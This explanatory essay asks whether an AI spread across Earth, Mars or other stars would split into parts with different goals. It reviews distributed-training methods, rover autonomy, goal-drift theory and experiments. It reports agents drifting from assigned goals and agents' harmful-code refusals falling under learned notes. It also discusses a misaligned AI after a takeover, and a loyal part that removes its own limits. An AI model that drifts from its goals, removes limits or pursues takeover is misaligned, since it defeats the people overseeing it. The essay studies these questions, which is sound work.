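A goal that the AI intends to revise is more like an ordinary database record. If the centre changes it, a colony at Proxima will pursue the old version for at least 4.24 years. If both sites revise it in the meantime, they will need an agreed way to reconcile the two versions. Combining them, which works for a list of planets, may not produce a goal that either site would accept.

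## Do delays on Earth and in the Solar System already force AI to work apart?

Distant sites that share a present-day AI model have to keep their copies of its weights in agreement. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. They change every few seconds during training but usually not at all once people are using the model, so delay is mostly a problem for training.

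### Why ordinary training keeps every site in step

A training program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and calculates a gradient, which is a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the error. One chip would take far too long, so developers load copies of the model onto many groups of chips, and each group calculates a gradient for its share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, and every copy makes the same change before the next batch. A group that skipped the averaging would calculate its next gradient for a slightly different model, and the copies would grow more different over time. Ordinary training prevents this by making every group wait for the slowest one at every step.

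In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI worked out how far delay limits the size of a model trained in this way. The argument in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* is that a larger model needs more data and so more steps. If the run has to finish in a fixed time, each step must get shorter, but no step can be shorter than the time the chips need to pass results to one another. With 20 tokens (word fragments) of data per weight, a model of N weights trained in batches of B tokens takes 20N/B steps. Each step needs four exchanges for every layer of the model. If there are L layers, each exchange takes a time t, and the whole run may last a time T, then

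N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × t)

For a three-month run with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and 9 microseconds per exchange, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ calculations, some 400,000 times as many as the largest run known at the time. Epoch AI calls this limit the "latency wall". Geography has little to do with it, because light covers nearly two kilometres of fibre in 9 microseconds, so most of that time must come from the equipment. Larger batches or fewer layers would raise the limit.

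Developers who spread a training run over several sites can keep the layer-by-layer exchanges inside each site and send only gradients between sites, once per batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies this to a hypothetical run 100 times larger than the largest at the time, divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. Signals cross the network in 24 milliseconds, but the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds because the gradients are so large. Even if all other work stopped during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable but would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

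Companies have started to do this on a smaller scale. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Between buildings, 99 per cent of messages arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Meta's next step is to link regions more than 200 kilometres apart, with delays of up to several milliseconds. *ScaleAcross Explorer* considers only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because other methods would make faults harder to find. NVIDIA tested a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds, and kept over 96 per cent of the efficiency of a single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of distant sites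 that work on one training job.

By the same arithmetic, this approach would fail over much longer distances. If two sites swapped gradients after each of the 1.8 million steps in Epoch AI's hypothetical run, and sat idle while waiting, putting one of them on the Moon would make the run about 27 per cent longer. With a site on Mars, the waiting alone would take more than ten years, even if the planet stayed at its nearest, and with one at Proxima Centauri it would take more than seven million years.

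### Training apart and merging later

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a training method that divides the chips into islands, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each island trains by itself for a set number of steps, then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The islands average these differences and use the average as a gradient to update the shared model, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. Every island starts the next round from the updated model.

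According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), islands can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of islands. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as training with a third less computing power. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 islands would need six times as much computing as a single site to reach the same quality. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) is more optimistic. It uses a simulator to estimate that the extra computing is trivial unless there are many islands with little memory and slow links, but acknowledges that the exact penalty for the largest models is unknown.

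The original DiLoCo still makes the islands wait for each other at the end of each round. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at each step, in the background, through a central program that merges whatever has arrived. An island that breaks down drops out until it recovers. They compare this to the choice in the CAP theorem, because their method keeps training going during failures by accepting copies that don't quite match.

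Training on separate islands of chips did little harm to model quality in tests. Researchers trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year. Eight islands spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could reorganise itself after each failure. Average scores on text tests were 69.8 and 69.7, and the two methods also matched at sizes up to 9 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a larger demonstration in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

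However, islands that never wait do noticeably worse. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed chips of different speeds and let the central program merge as soon as one island reported, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting up to one step, so that more islands could contribute to each merge, brought it back to 37.0.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to strangers' computers. It describes training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 participants contributing to each round. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates that the software had compressed more than 146-fold. Because anyone could join, the software also checked updates for signs of copying or poor work and left out those that looked suspicious. The finished model scored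 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it leaves the model far behind the leading ones. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models.

Between exchanges, the copies learn different things, but they are still trained towards the same goal because every island measures its errors in the same way. Small differences between the copies do little harm. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact merge at the end of each round with an approximate one that leaves the copies slightly different. Training still converged about as well as with DiLoCo. Transmission errors are more serious because they can add up from round to round. In *A Link Budget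 for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites training a very small model over imperfect fibre links, so that each site received a slightly different version of every update. The model's error was 0.8 per cent higher than with perfect links after 40 rounds and 28.6 per cent higher after 640. Sending every site an exact copy of the central model once every ten rounds reduced the final figure to 0.9 per cent. When sites missed about a quarter of the rounds, the error rose by about 7 per cent if the outages were short and 16 per cent if they were long.

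DiLoCo makes training with a site on Mars more plausible. If Epoch AI's hypothetical run exchanged updates once every 500 steps, it would need only 3,600 exchanges, and waiting for Mars would add between 8 and 56 days to the 100-day run. Nobody has shown that 500 separate steps would work for so large a model. The amount of data would be a much bigger obstacle. One update for the model's 72 trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, would take about a year and a half to send at 6 megabits a second, roughly the maximum rate of the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's radio. With a site at Proxima, the data rate would hardly matter, because the waiting would still take 15,000 years.

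### Copies that never meet

After training, a company can install the model's weights in data centres around the world. Each copy answers its own users without needing to contact the others. The copies have the same skills and tendencies when given the same input, and they would not change if the cable between two continents broke for a year. Their answers still vary, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random and every conversation contains different text, but those differences disappear when the conversation ends.

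The copies therefore share the same goals, to the extent that the model has goals, but they don't form a single mind. The company also keeps control, since it can replace the weights at every site.

Separate memories make copies of an AI less alike. Many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, keep notes that the software feeds back to them in later sessions. Two copies with different notes may hold different beliefs about the same project and respond differently to the same request. But their weights are still the same, so erasing the notes or sharing them between the copies makes the copies alike again.

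Copies that learned on the job by changing their weights would be harder to bring back together. They would differ even when they received the same input, and erasing their notes would not help. Their owner could restore the original weights and lose everything the copies had learned, or try to combine the new versions. Developers already combine copies of a model that they have trained on different data or for different purposes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes the similarity to merging the islands' work in DiLoCo. In both cases, the changes can interfere with one another. Researchers have begun to test whether such learning also shifts a copy's goals.

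A mild version of this problem already occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program strengthens whatever worked. To avoid waiting for the latest weights, developers often let copies of the model practise with weights two to five updates old. Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines. The old weights do no lasting harm because each copy soon receives new ones.

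### Teams of agents

Copies that work on the same job do have to coordinate. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of the company's Claude model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, of about 100,000 lines. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the software that tracked changes made the second choose another. This worked until the team tried to compile the Linux operating system's kernel, which was effectively a single task. Every agent then ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved the problem by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent looked for bugs in a different part. The agents were worse at dividing the work because they were identical and tended to make the same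 choice.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, first had agents of equal rank lock a shared file while they claimed tasks. The company reported in January 2026 that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. It then made some agents planners, which create tasks, and others workers, which complete them without consulting each other. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents could work on one project.

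None of these difficulties came from distance. An agent takes seconds or minutes to produce a piece of work, whereas a message takes about a tenth of a second to get halfway round the Earth, so putting all twenty of Cursor's agents in one rack would not have helped much. Like a company, they needed a division of labour because asking everyone about everything takes too long, even when everyone is in the same building.

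### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI hardware in orbit, where some paths are in almost constant sunlight. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one of NVIDIA's H100 chips in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. In the same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The project's sample design has 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres wide, at an altitude of 650 kilometres. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres.

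Orbital data centres would barely change the delays that already affect AI. A signal from a satellite 650 kilometres overhead reaches the ground in 2.2 milliseconds, and one from 2,000 kilometres in 6.7. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so a signal may arrive sooner from a low satellite overhead than from a data centre in a neighbouring state. Within Google's cluster, a laser signal would take at most 7 microseconds. The path is longer when a satellite is on the far side of the Earth, but still comparable to a long-distance cable. Cost, cooling and radiation are much more likely than delay to decide whether orbital data centres succeed.

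### Who drives a Mars rover?

On Mars, delay already forces people to delegate. If controllers on Earth had to approve every metre that the Perseverance rover drove, a signal delay of 11 minutes each way would limit it to less than three metres an hour. Driving itself, it can cover about 120 metres an hour. The orbiters that relay most of its data add to the delay because they pass overhead only a few times a day, so the team usually sends one set of instructions for each Martian day.

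Perseverance's team on Earth chooses the destination, the rocks to sample and the areas to avoid. The rover photographs the ground ahead, builds a three-dimensional map and picks a path around obstacles. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that navigation software assessed the ground for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. By December 2025, according to NASA, the rover had relied on autonomous driving for more than 90 per cent of its journey. The rover can also choose some rocks to examine with its laser and rearrange its schedule when a task finishes early.

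Until recently, small errors in the rover's estimate of its position could add up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive. The rover would then stop early in case it had strayed into dangerous ground, and wait a day or more for Earth to locate it. In February 2026, NASA announced that the rover could now find its own position to within about 25 centimetres by comparing its photographs with a stored map made from orbit, which takes about two minutes. Here too, the designers avoided the wait for Earth by sending information, in this case the map, in advance.

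In December 2025, Perseverance also made the first drives on another planet that an AI model had planned. According to NASA, it covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, along routes planned with Claude. The planning took place on Earth, where the model studied images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and proposed a series of points for the rover to drive through. Engineers then checked the commands in a simulation covering more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The AI took over work that human planners normally do, but the division of decisions between Earth and the rover stayed the same.

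About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA sends no commands for roughly two weeks. The rovers stay parked and carry out simple tasks assigned in advance, such as recording the weather. This cautious approach works because very little on Mars requires a rover to act quickly. A settlement could not wait like this. The Space Review points out that a habitat cannot suspend life support during a legal dispute, so each outpost would need some authority of its own.

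The same essay concludes that no single capital could govern in any ordinary sense across such delays. The rovers are at least a partial counterexample, because one team on Earth has directed Perseverance since 2021 while leaving nearly all the steering to the rover. But they are an easy case, because a rover has no interests of its own and could use its freedom only to change where it drives.

On Earth, delay makes AI systems somewhat less efficient and gives developers a reason to keep frequent exchanges local, but it doesn't make the parts compete, because they aren't separated for long enough. A participant in *Covenant-72B* worked alone for 20 minutes before synchronizing its copy of the model with the others, and even a rover rarely goes more than a few days without new instructions. If an AI on one planet did split into competing parts, the cause would have to be something other than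 the speed of light, such as parts learning separately for long periods without anyone merging the results, or owners wanting different things.

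## Why would a part that shares the whole's goals come to differ?

Suppose an AI sends a perfect copy of itself to Proxima Centauri, and nothing damages the copy's memory. The two could still want different things a thousand years later, and in some cases they would on the first day. Distance lets each act on its own version of the goal for years before the other finds out, though it doesn't cause the difference by itself.

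### Learning from different experience

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could keep the same goals for millions of years. They first note that people's goals change when they go hungry, grow older, come under social pressure, or hear new information or a new argument. This was probably useful to our ancestors, because humans pursue things that tended to lead to reproductive success rather than deliberately pursuing reproductive success itself, and the best things to pursue depend on a person's age and circumstances.

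An AI need not inherit these causes of drift. Developers who understood how training had formed its goals could remove many of them. If the AI already aimed at almost exactly what its training rewarded, it is hard to see why training would favour a change in its goals.

Error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy to repair damage, can ensure that a computer keeps its data intact and runs its programs correctly. But they don't prevent changes that come from processing new data correctly, and an AI that acts in the world must learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are stored in a separate file, it can learn without changing them. Human values, however, seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AI's values are like that, anything it learns might shift them slightly. Finnveden and colleagues think that such drift could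 turn out to be exceptionally rare, but that nobody can be confident of this yet.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the example of a customer-service agent that keeps a memory of past conversations. It finds that customers who get refunds tend to leave good ratings, and it starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. Every record in its memory is accurate, and nothing has malfunctioned. A copy that had served different customers might have learned something different.

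Two parts may diverge even if they learn the same things, because they learn them in a different order. Finnveden and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if an AI's judgement depends on the order in which it encountered various arguments. Distant sites can't avoid learning things in different orders. A site at the Sun learns of its own discoveries at once and of Proxima's 4.24 years later, and the reverse is true for a site at Proxima.

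It can be hard to tell whether a part that has changed has gone wrong. An agent might reorder its priorities because it received new intelligence, as it should, or because it misread its orders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists telling these cases apart as an open problem with no standard test. It would be even harder for a centre judging a colony four light-years away, because the centre would not know what the colony now knows.

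### When the terms of a goal change meaning

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The stored goal has not changed, but the agent can no longer work out what the goal requires.

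This example comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new one in which its old goal has no clear meaning. De Blanc's approach is to translate. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ matches each state x of the new model to a state of the old one, then

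value of x = U(φ(x))

Where φ divides a new state among several old ones, the agent takes the average.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four squares until it discovers a fifth. A program searched for the translation between the two models that best preserved their predictions about what the agent would see and where its movements would take it. The translation matched the ends to the ends, so the agent would go to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The new middle square had no single counterpart, and the program split it about equally between the old second and third squares. An agent that had wanted to stand in the second square from the left would therefore value the middle square about half as much as it had valued the old second square, and it isn't obvious whether that is right or wrong.

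The search started from random guesses and reached several different translations, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs. So two copies that went through the same crisis separately could settle on different answers. For a five-square corridor they could avoid this by searching longer, but de Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large models.

Such crises may be rarer than the temperature example suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain tables and chairs instead of quarks. People did not stop wanting warm rooms when physicists discovered quantum mechanics. The survey leaves open what happens to values when the high-level concepts themselves shift. An AI at Proxima with orders to protect people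 might find that the colonists there had moved their minds into computers, and it would have to decide whether they still counted as people. The AI at the Sun, which had never faced the question in practice, might decide differently.

### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Two exact copies with the goal "keep me running" have identically worded goals, but "me" refers to a different machine in each case. If there is only enough power for one of them, they are in conflict from the start. Neither copy's goal has drifted, so error correction would preserve the conflict.

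Finnveden and colleagues raise this as a difficulty with making AGI by copying human brains, since each copy would pursue its own happiness. The original has a good reason to fix the problem before making copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, observes that if an agent is about to create two others and cares equally about both, it will probably do best if they also care equally about each other. A careful AI could therefore rewrite its goals to remove references to itself, but it would have to find all of them, including less obvious ones such as "my colony" or "my successors".

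A part may also put its own job ahead of the goal that the job serves. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this in teams of AI agents, where an agent that checks answers gives too much weight to accepting only those beyond doubt and too little to finishing the work. An interstellar AI would have to give its parts different jobs, because different stars would need different work, and a part might do the same job for thousands of years.

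### Mistakes in designing a successor

A part that lasts long enough will want to replace itself with something better. *Embedded Agency* compares this problem to royal succession and identifies two difficulties. The part may not understand its own goals well enough to write them out in full. And a successor is worth building only if it can learn and do things the part can't, so the part can't check all the successor's decisions in advance.

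The AI at Proxima might build a cleverer one to run its mines and describe everything it wants, except that it would never break up a comet that might contain microbes. It would leave this out because it has never found such a comet and so has never noticed the preference. If the successor found one, it would mine it, following its written goal exactly. According to the survey, building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same, because to an agent that is part of the world, its future self is one more thing in that world.

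A careful agent might insist on a proof that its successor would always judge correctly. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the agent would have to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make, yet it cannot affirm that its own reasoning is sound. This follows from Martin Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system able to handle basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent relying on such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same rules reasons soundly. Logicians have found partial ways round this, including endless chains of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power.

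In practice, an AI would probably settle for good evidence, which would leave some risk at each handover. If each handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling the goals, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 handovers, and about a 14 per cent chance of surviving that many in both of two separate lines of successors. The real risk could be much higher or lower. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results on goal preservation apply to idealised agents, and that how well real systems would preserve their goals over many successive revisions is an open question.

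### The cost of keeping parts obedient

An AI could limit how much its parts drift by forbidding them to learn much or to redesign themselves. A probe with read-only software that wiped its memory every month could not drift far, but it would also forget that the local dust wore out its drills twice as fast as expected. Armies face the same choice, since units that can make decisions in the field usually fight better than those that must wait for orders.

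Such limits don't change a part's goals directly, but their drawbacks give the centre a reason to relax them, and the part can then drift in the other ways. A perfectly loyal part might also disobey the centre and remove the limits itself, because it shares the centre's goals and sees that it could achieve more without them.

### Shulman and Hanson on loyal copies

Shulman argued in 2010 that copies of emulated human brains, or ems, could be far more loyal to one another than humans are. He predicted that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An owner could save an em at its most productive, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Ems that accepted this would outcompete ems that wanted to live on, especially once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running an em.

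The same method would keep the copies loyal. The group could test a saved em exhaustively, stage situations to tempt it and inspect its software directly. Every new copy would start with the motives that had passed these tests, and the group would delete each copy before experience could change its motives much. Shulman imagined billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch every other resident.

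Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that he did not think shared values would make coordination effortless. Evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty at small scales and much weaker loyalty at large ones. Values agree more within one brain than within a family, and more within a firm than within a nation. He also doubted that a large mind's values could easily be separated from the rest of it. If the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change independently too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

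Hanson also thought that Shulman's fresh copies would hold back innovation. Ems that had adapted to different tasks might be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills, and a single em that was best on average might be much worse at each task than a specialist. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the same gains without shared values. He accepted that many copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate a little more easily, but saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilisation.

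One reader objected that light travels fast and information takes few resources to send, so the parts of a future system would pool their knowledge instead of evolving separately. Settled regions could do research and beam the results to the frontier. The reader added that a galactic federation could tolerate some drift, as long as the rebels were too few or too weak to threaten it.

The first point is much stronger for a planet than for a galaxy, where shared results would arrive years or millennia late. The second point is sound, but it is more about unity of control than unity of goals. It also assumes that a rebel stays weak until the federation notices and responds.

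Shulman's scheme needs no contact with home, because a colony could keep the saved em in its own archive. But the scheme suits short tasks, and governing a distant colony might take decades of local knowledge. Shulman allowed for longer tasks by saving the em again after it had learned what the job required, but the new copy would also contain any other changes the em had undergone by then. He seems to have had a single planet in mind, since he expected ems to try to form a singleton before dispersal in space made it infeasible.

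### Goal drift in present AI agents

Experiments on language models test these ideas only in a limited way. Most last hours or less and study goals given to a model in written instructions, and researchers often deliberately apply pressure to change those goals.

In the best-known design, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget an agent put into suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

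All four models drifted from their assigned goals. Averaged over 20 runs, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents more forcefully that the assigned goal was their only one nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit first, as a temporary means, and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, including those with a first phase of 64 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

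The agents seemed to drift more from imitating their own past behaviour than from forgetting the goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the first phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agents' own actions with nonsense, drift rose with the amount of nonsense. They consider this suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

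Newer models did much better under the original pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift in any of them over 30 steps. They then had the models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most models recovered well in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

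This inherited drift is a problem for Shulman's fresh copies. A new AI at a colony would have to read its predecessor's records to do its job, and it might pick up the drift from them even if its software came straight from the original design.

Some drift leads back towards what a model learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing instruction and 12 tasks in a row, while comments in the code argued against the instruction. When the instruction favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini went from never violating it to violating it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security over efficiency. This tendency might even help distant copies of one model stay unified, since the same training would pull them all the same way. But not every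 model drifted towards the safer value. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from protecting privacy when comments in the code encouraged it to.

Learning can also weaken behaviour that came from training. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies from its experience. With these notes, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's weights had not changed. In a separate test, models that trained themselves on tasks they had created became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. Fewer refusals don't prove that an agent has new goals, since it may only have become more inclined to finish coding tasks. But the change resembles the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe, which comes from processing new experience correctly.

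A group can differ from its design even when its members hardly drift. In the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9 per cent of the characters played by GPT-4o changed their values by the strict measure, yet the population's mix of values differed from the one the researchers had assigned. They measured drift starting from each character's first two conversations, so much of the difference probably arose by then, as the model took on the role, rather than through slow drift afterwards.

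Even short statements of values can affect what an agent builds. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents using Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions, and restored each agent's original values before every session. On a programming-contest problem, all ten runs with values of openness to change outscored all ten with values of conservation, and agents with different values wrote different kinds of program. When the agents could revise their own values, the gaps in performance narrowed. This doesn't establish that the agents' values became more alike, though they may have.

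These results don't tell us how fast an advanced AI's goals would drift over centuries. Such an AI could work hard to keep its goals, and the improvement in results from 2025 to 2026 suggests that better models resist at least simple pressure. But the experiments do show that software can move away from an assigned goal even when it is working correctly, and that a successor can inherit the change.

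### An AI's own alignment problem

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A misaligned AI that had taken over the Earth would face the same problem with every part it sent out of easy reach.

A unified AI would have some advantages over its human makers in keeping its parts aligned. It could copy itself instead of designing a new mind from nothing, and it could test the copies for as long as it liked. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution without serious rivals needs to solve only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. Its agents don't need to be superhuman, and because they don't have to compete with unaligned ones, it can use checks that take a lot of time and resources. They leave aside what would happen after an AI takeover, but the argument seems to apply there too, at least until distant colonies become strong enough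 to be rivals.

A misaligned AI would probably have acquired its goals by accident, in training aimed at something else. Like Agent-4 in AI 2027, it might have competing drives and no clear statement of what it wants. It could pass on these goals without understanding them by copying itself exactly, but each copy would then have to work out for itself what they meant in a new place.

In one online debate, a participant argued that no AI could avoid conflict among its parts, because the speed of light would force it to rely on distant agents, and large human organisations are full of conflicting goals. Another replied that ant colonies mostly avoid such conflicts, and that humans are a poor guide because evolution made each of them selfish. The first answered that even an animal's body can develop cancer. Ants do show that a part need not be selfish, but they never have to reinterpret their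 colony's goals or design cleverer ants, as an AI's distant agents might have to do with their own goals and successors.

Some writers infer that an AI might be cautious about expanding, or might send out only weak and inflexible parts, if it thought the harm from losing control would outweigh the value of the extra territory. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an institution is so afraid of drift that it halts technological progress. They note that it might then be unable to leave the Earth before the planet's end.

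If the AI did solve the problem of drift, the outcome could be worse for everyone else, because its copies would keep any bad goals indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues warn that even an incoherent set of values could last if an institution prevented the philosophical progress that would expose it. Shulman likewise thought that armies of loyal copies could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Drift would leave room for change, but a copy that abandons a bad goal has no particular reason to adopt a better one.

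## Can copying errors be kept out of self-replicating probes?

Even a probe that never learned anything could end up with different goals from its makers if the file storing its goals were damaged. Cosmic rays flip bits in computer memory, and worn tools make worse tools. A probe that copied itself might pass on some of this damage, and each generation would add more. After thousands of generations, the probes might have little in common with the original. This objection is almost as old as the idea of filling a galaxy with self-replicating probes.

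### Tipler, Sagan and the runaway probe

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that extraterrestrial civilisations don't exist. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he expected any species that communicated between stars to develop a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything it has instructions for, including itself. One such machine would let its owners use another star's resources, and it would never become obsolete because they could send it new designs by radio.

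Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) estimates that the copies would fill the galaxy in about 300 million years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites estimates by the astrophysicist Michael Hart of 650,000 to 2 million years for faster probes, flying at a tenth of the speed of light. Either way, an older civilisation would have had plenty of time to reach the Solar System. Since nobody has found a probe here, Tipler concluded that nobody had ever launched one.

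The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had calculated a filling time within a factor of three of Tipler's, so they disagreed with him mainly about motives. In 1983, they replied that no one sensible would build self-replicating probes because they were too much like viruses. According to Centauri Dreams' summary of their paper, the probes would spread unchecked and endanger their makers and any species they met.

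The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised a similar worry in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters from March 1982. He wrote that the machines would mutate as living things do, because no template can guarantee a faithful copy and cosmic rays would keep altering them. They might compete with their makers for raw materials, or return to attack them. He thought a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly a thousand light-years. Three other readers predicted that the probes would eventually stop recognising their own kind and mine one another for parts, and said that flawless repair would take infinite energy.

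Barrow and Tipler accept that no copying process is perfect, and that a probe might lose the program that keeps it under control. They suggest building this program so deeply into the rest of the software that a probe without it couldn't reproduce. The makers could also keep the probes less intelligent than themselves and settle their own people at each star to destroy any that escaped control. But Barrow and Tipler think the makers most likely wouldn't mind losing control, because an intelligent probe would be a person with a right to freedom. Tipler repeated this argument in a December 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, saying that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction just because that person is made of metal.

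An AI that had sent out probes to pursue its own goals would presumably mind copying errors a great deal. Building the control program into the rest of each probe's systems would help if a probe lost the whole program, but a probe with one wrong number in that program might still reproduce well.

Ellery (2022) writes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the debate ended without a clear winner. Part of it was about whether every civilisation would show restraint, which is hard to settle. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* considers such restraint unrealistic because the machines would be so useful. Arithmetic can, however, largely answer how often copying errors would get through.

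### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that natural selection can preserve only a limited amount of information if copying is unreliable. Suppose that a design has L units, that each copying gets any one unit wrong with probability u, and that the intact design reproduces σ times as fast as damaged versions. A fraction (1 − u)^L of the copies will be perfect. The intact design survives only if these perfect copies make up for the spoiled ones, which requires roughly

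u × L < ln σ

Beyond this threshold, damaged versions crowd out the original even though they reproduce more slowly. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) warns that a self-replicating machine that can make all its own parts would still eventually fail if errors built up over generations.

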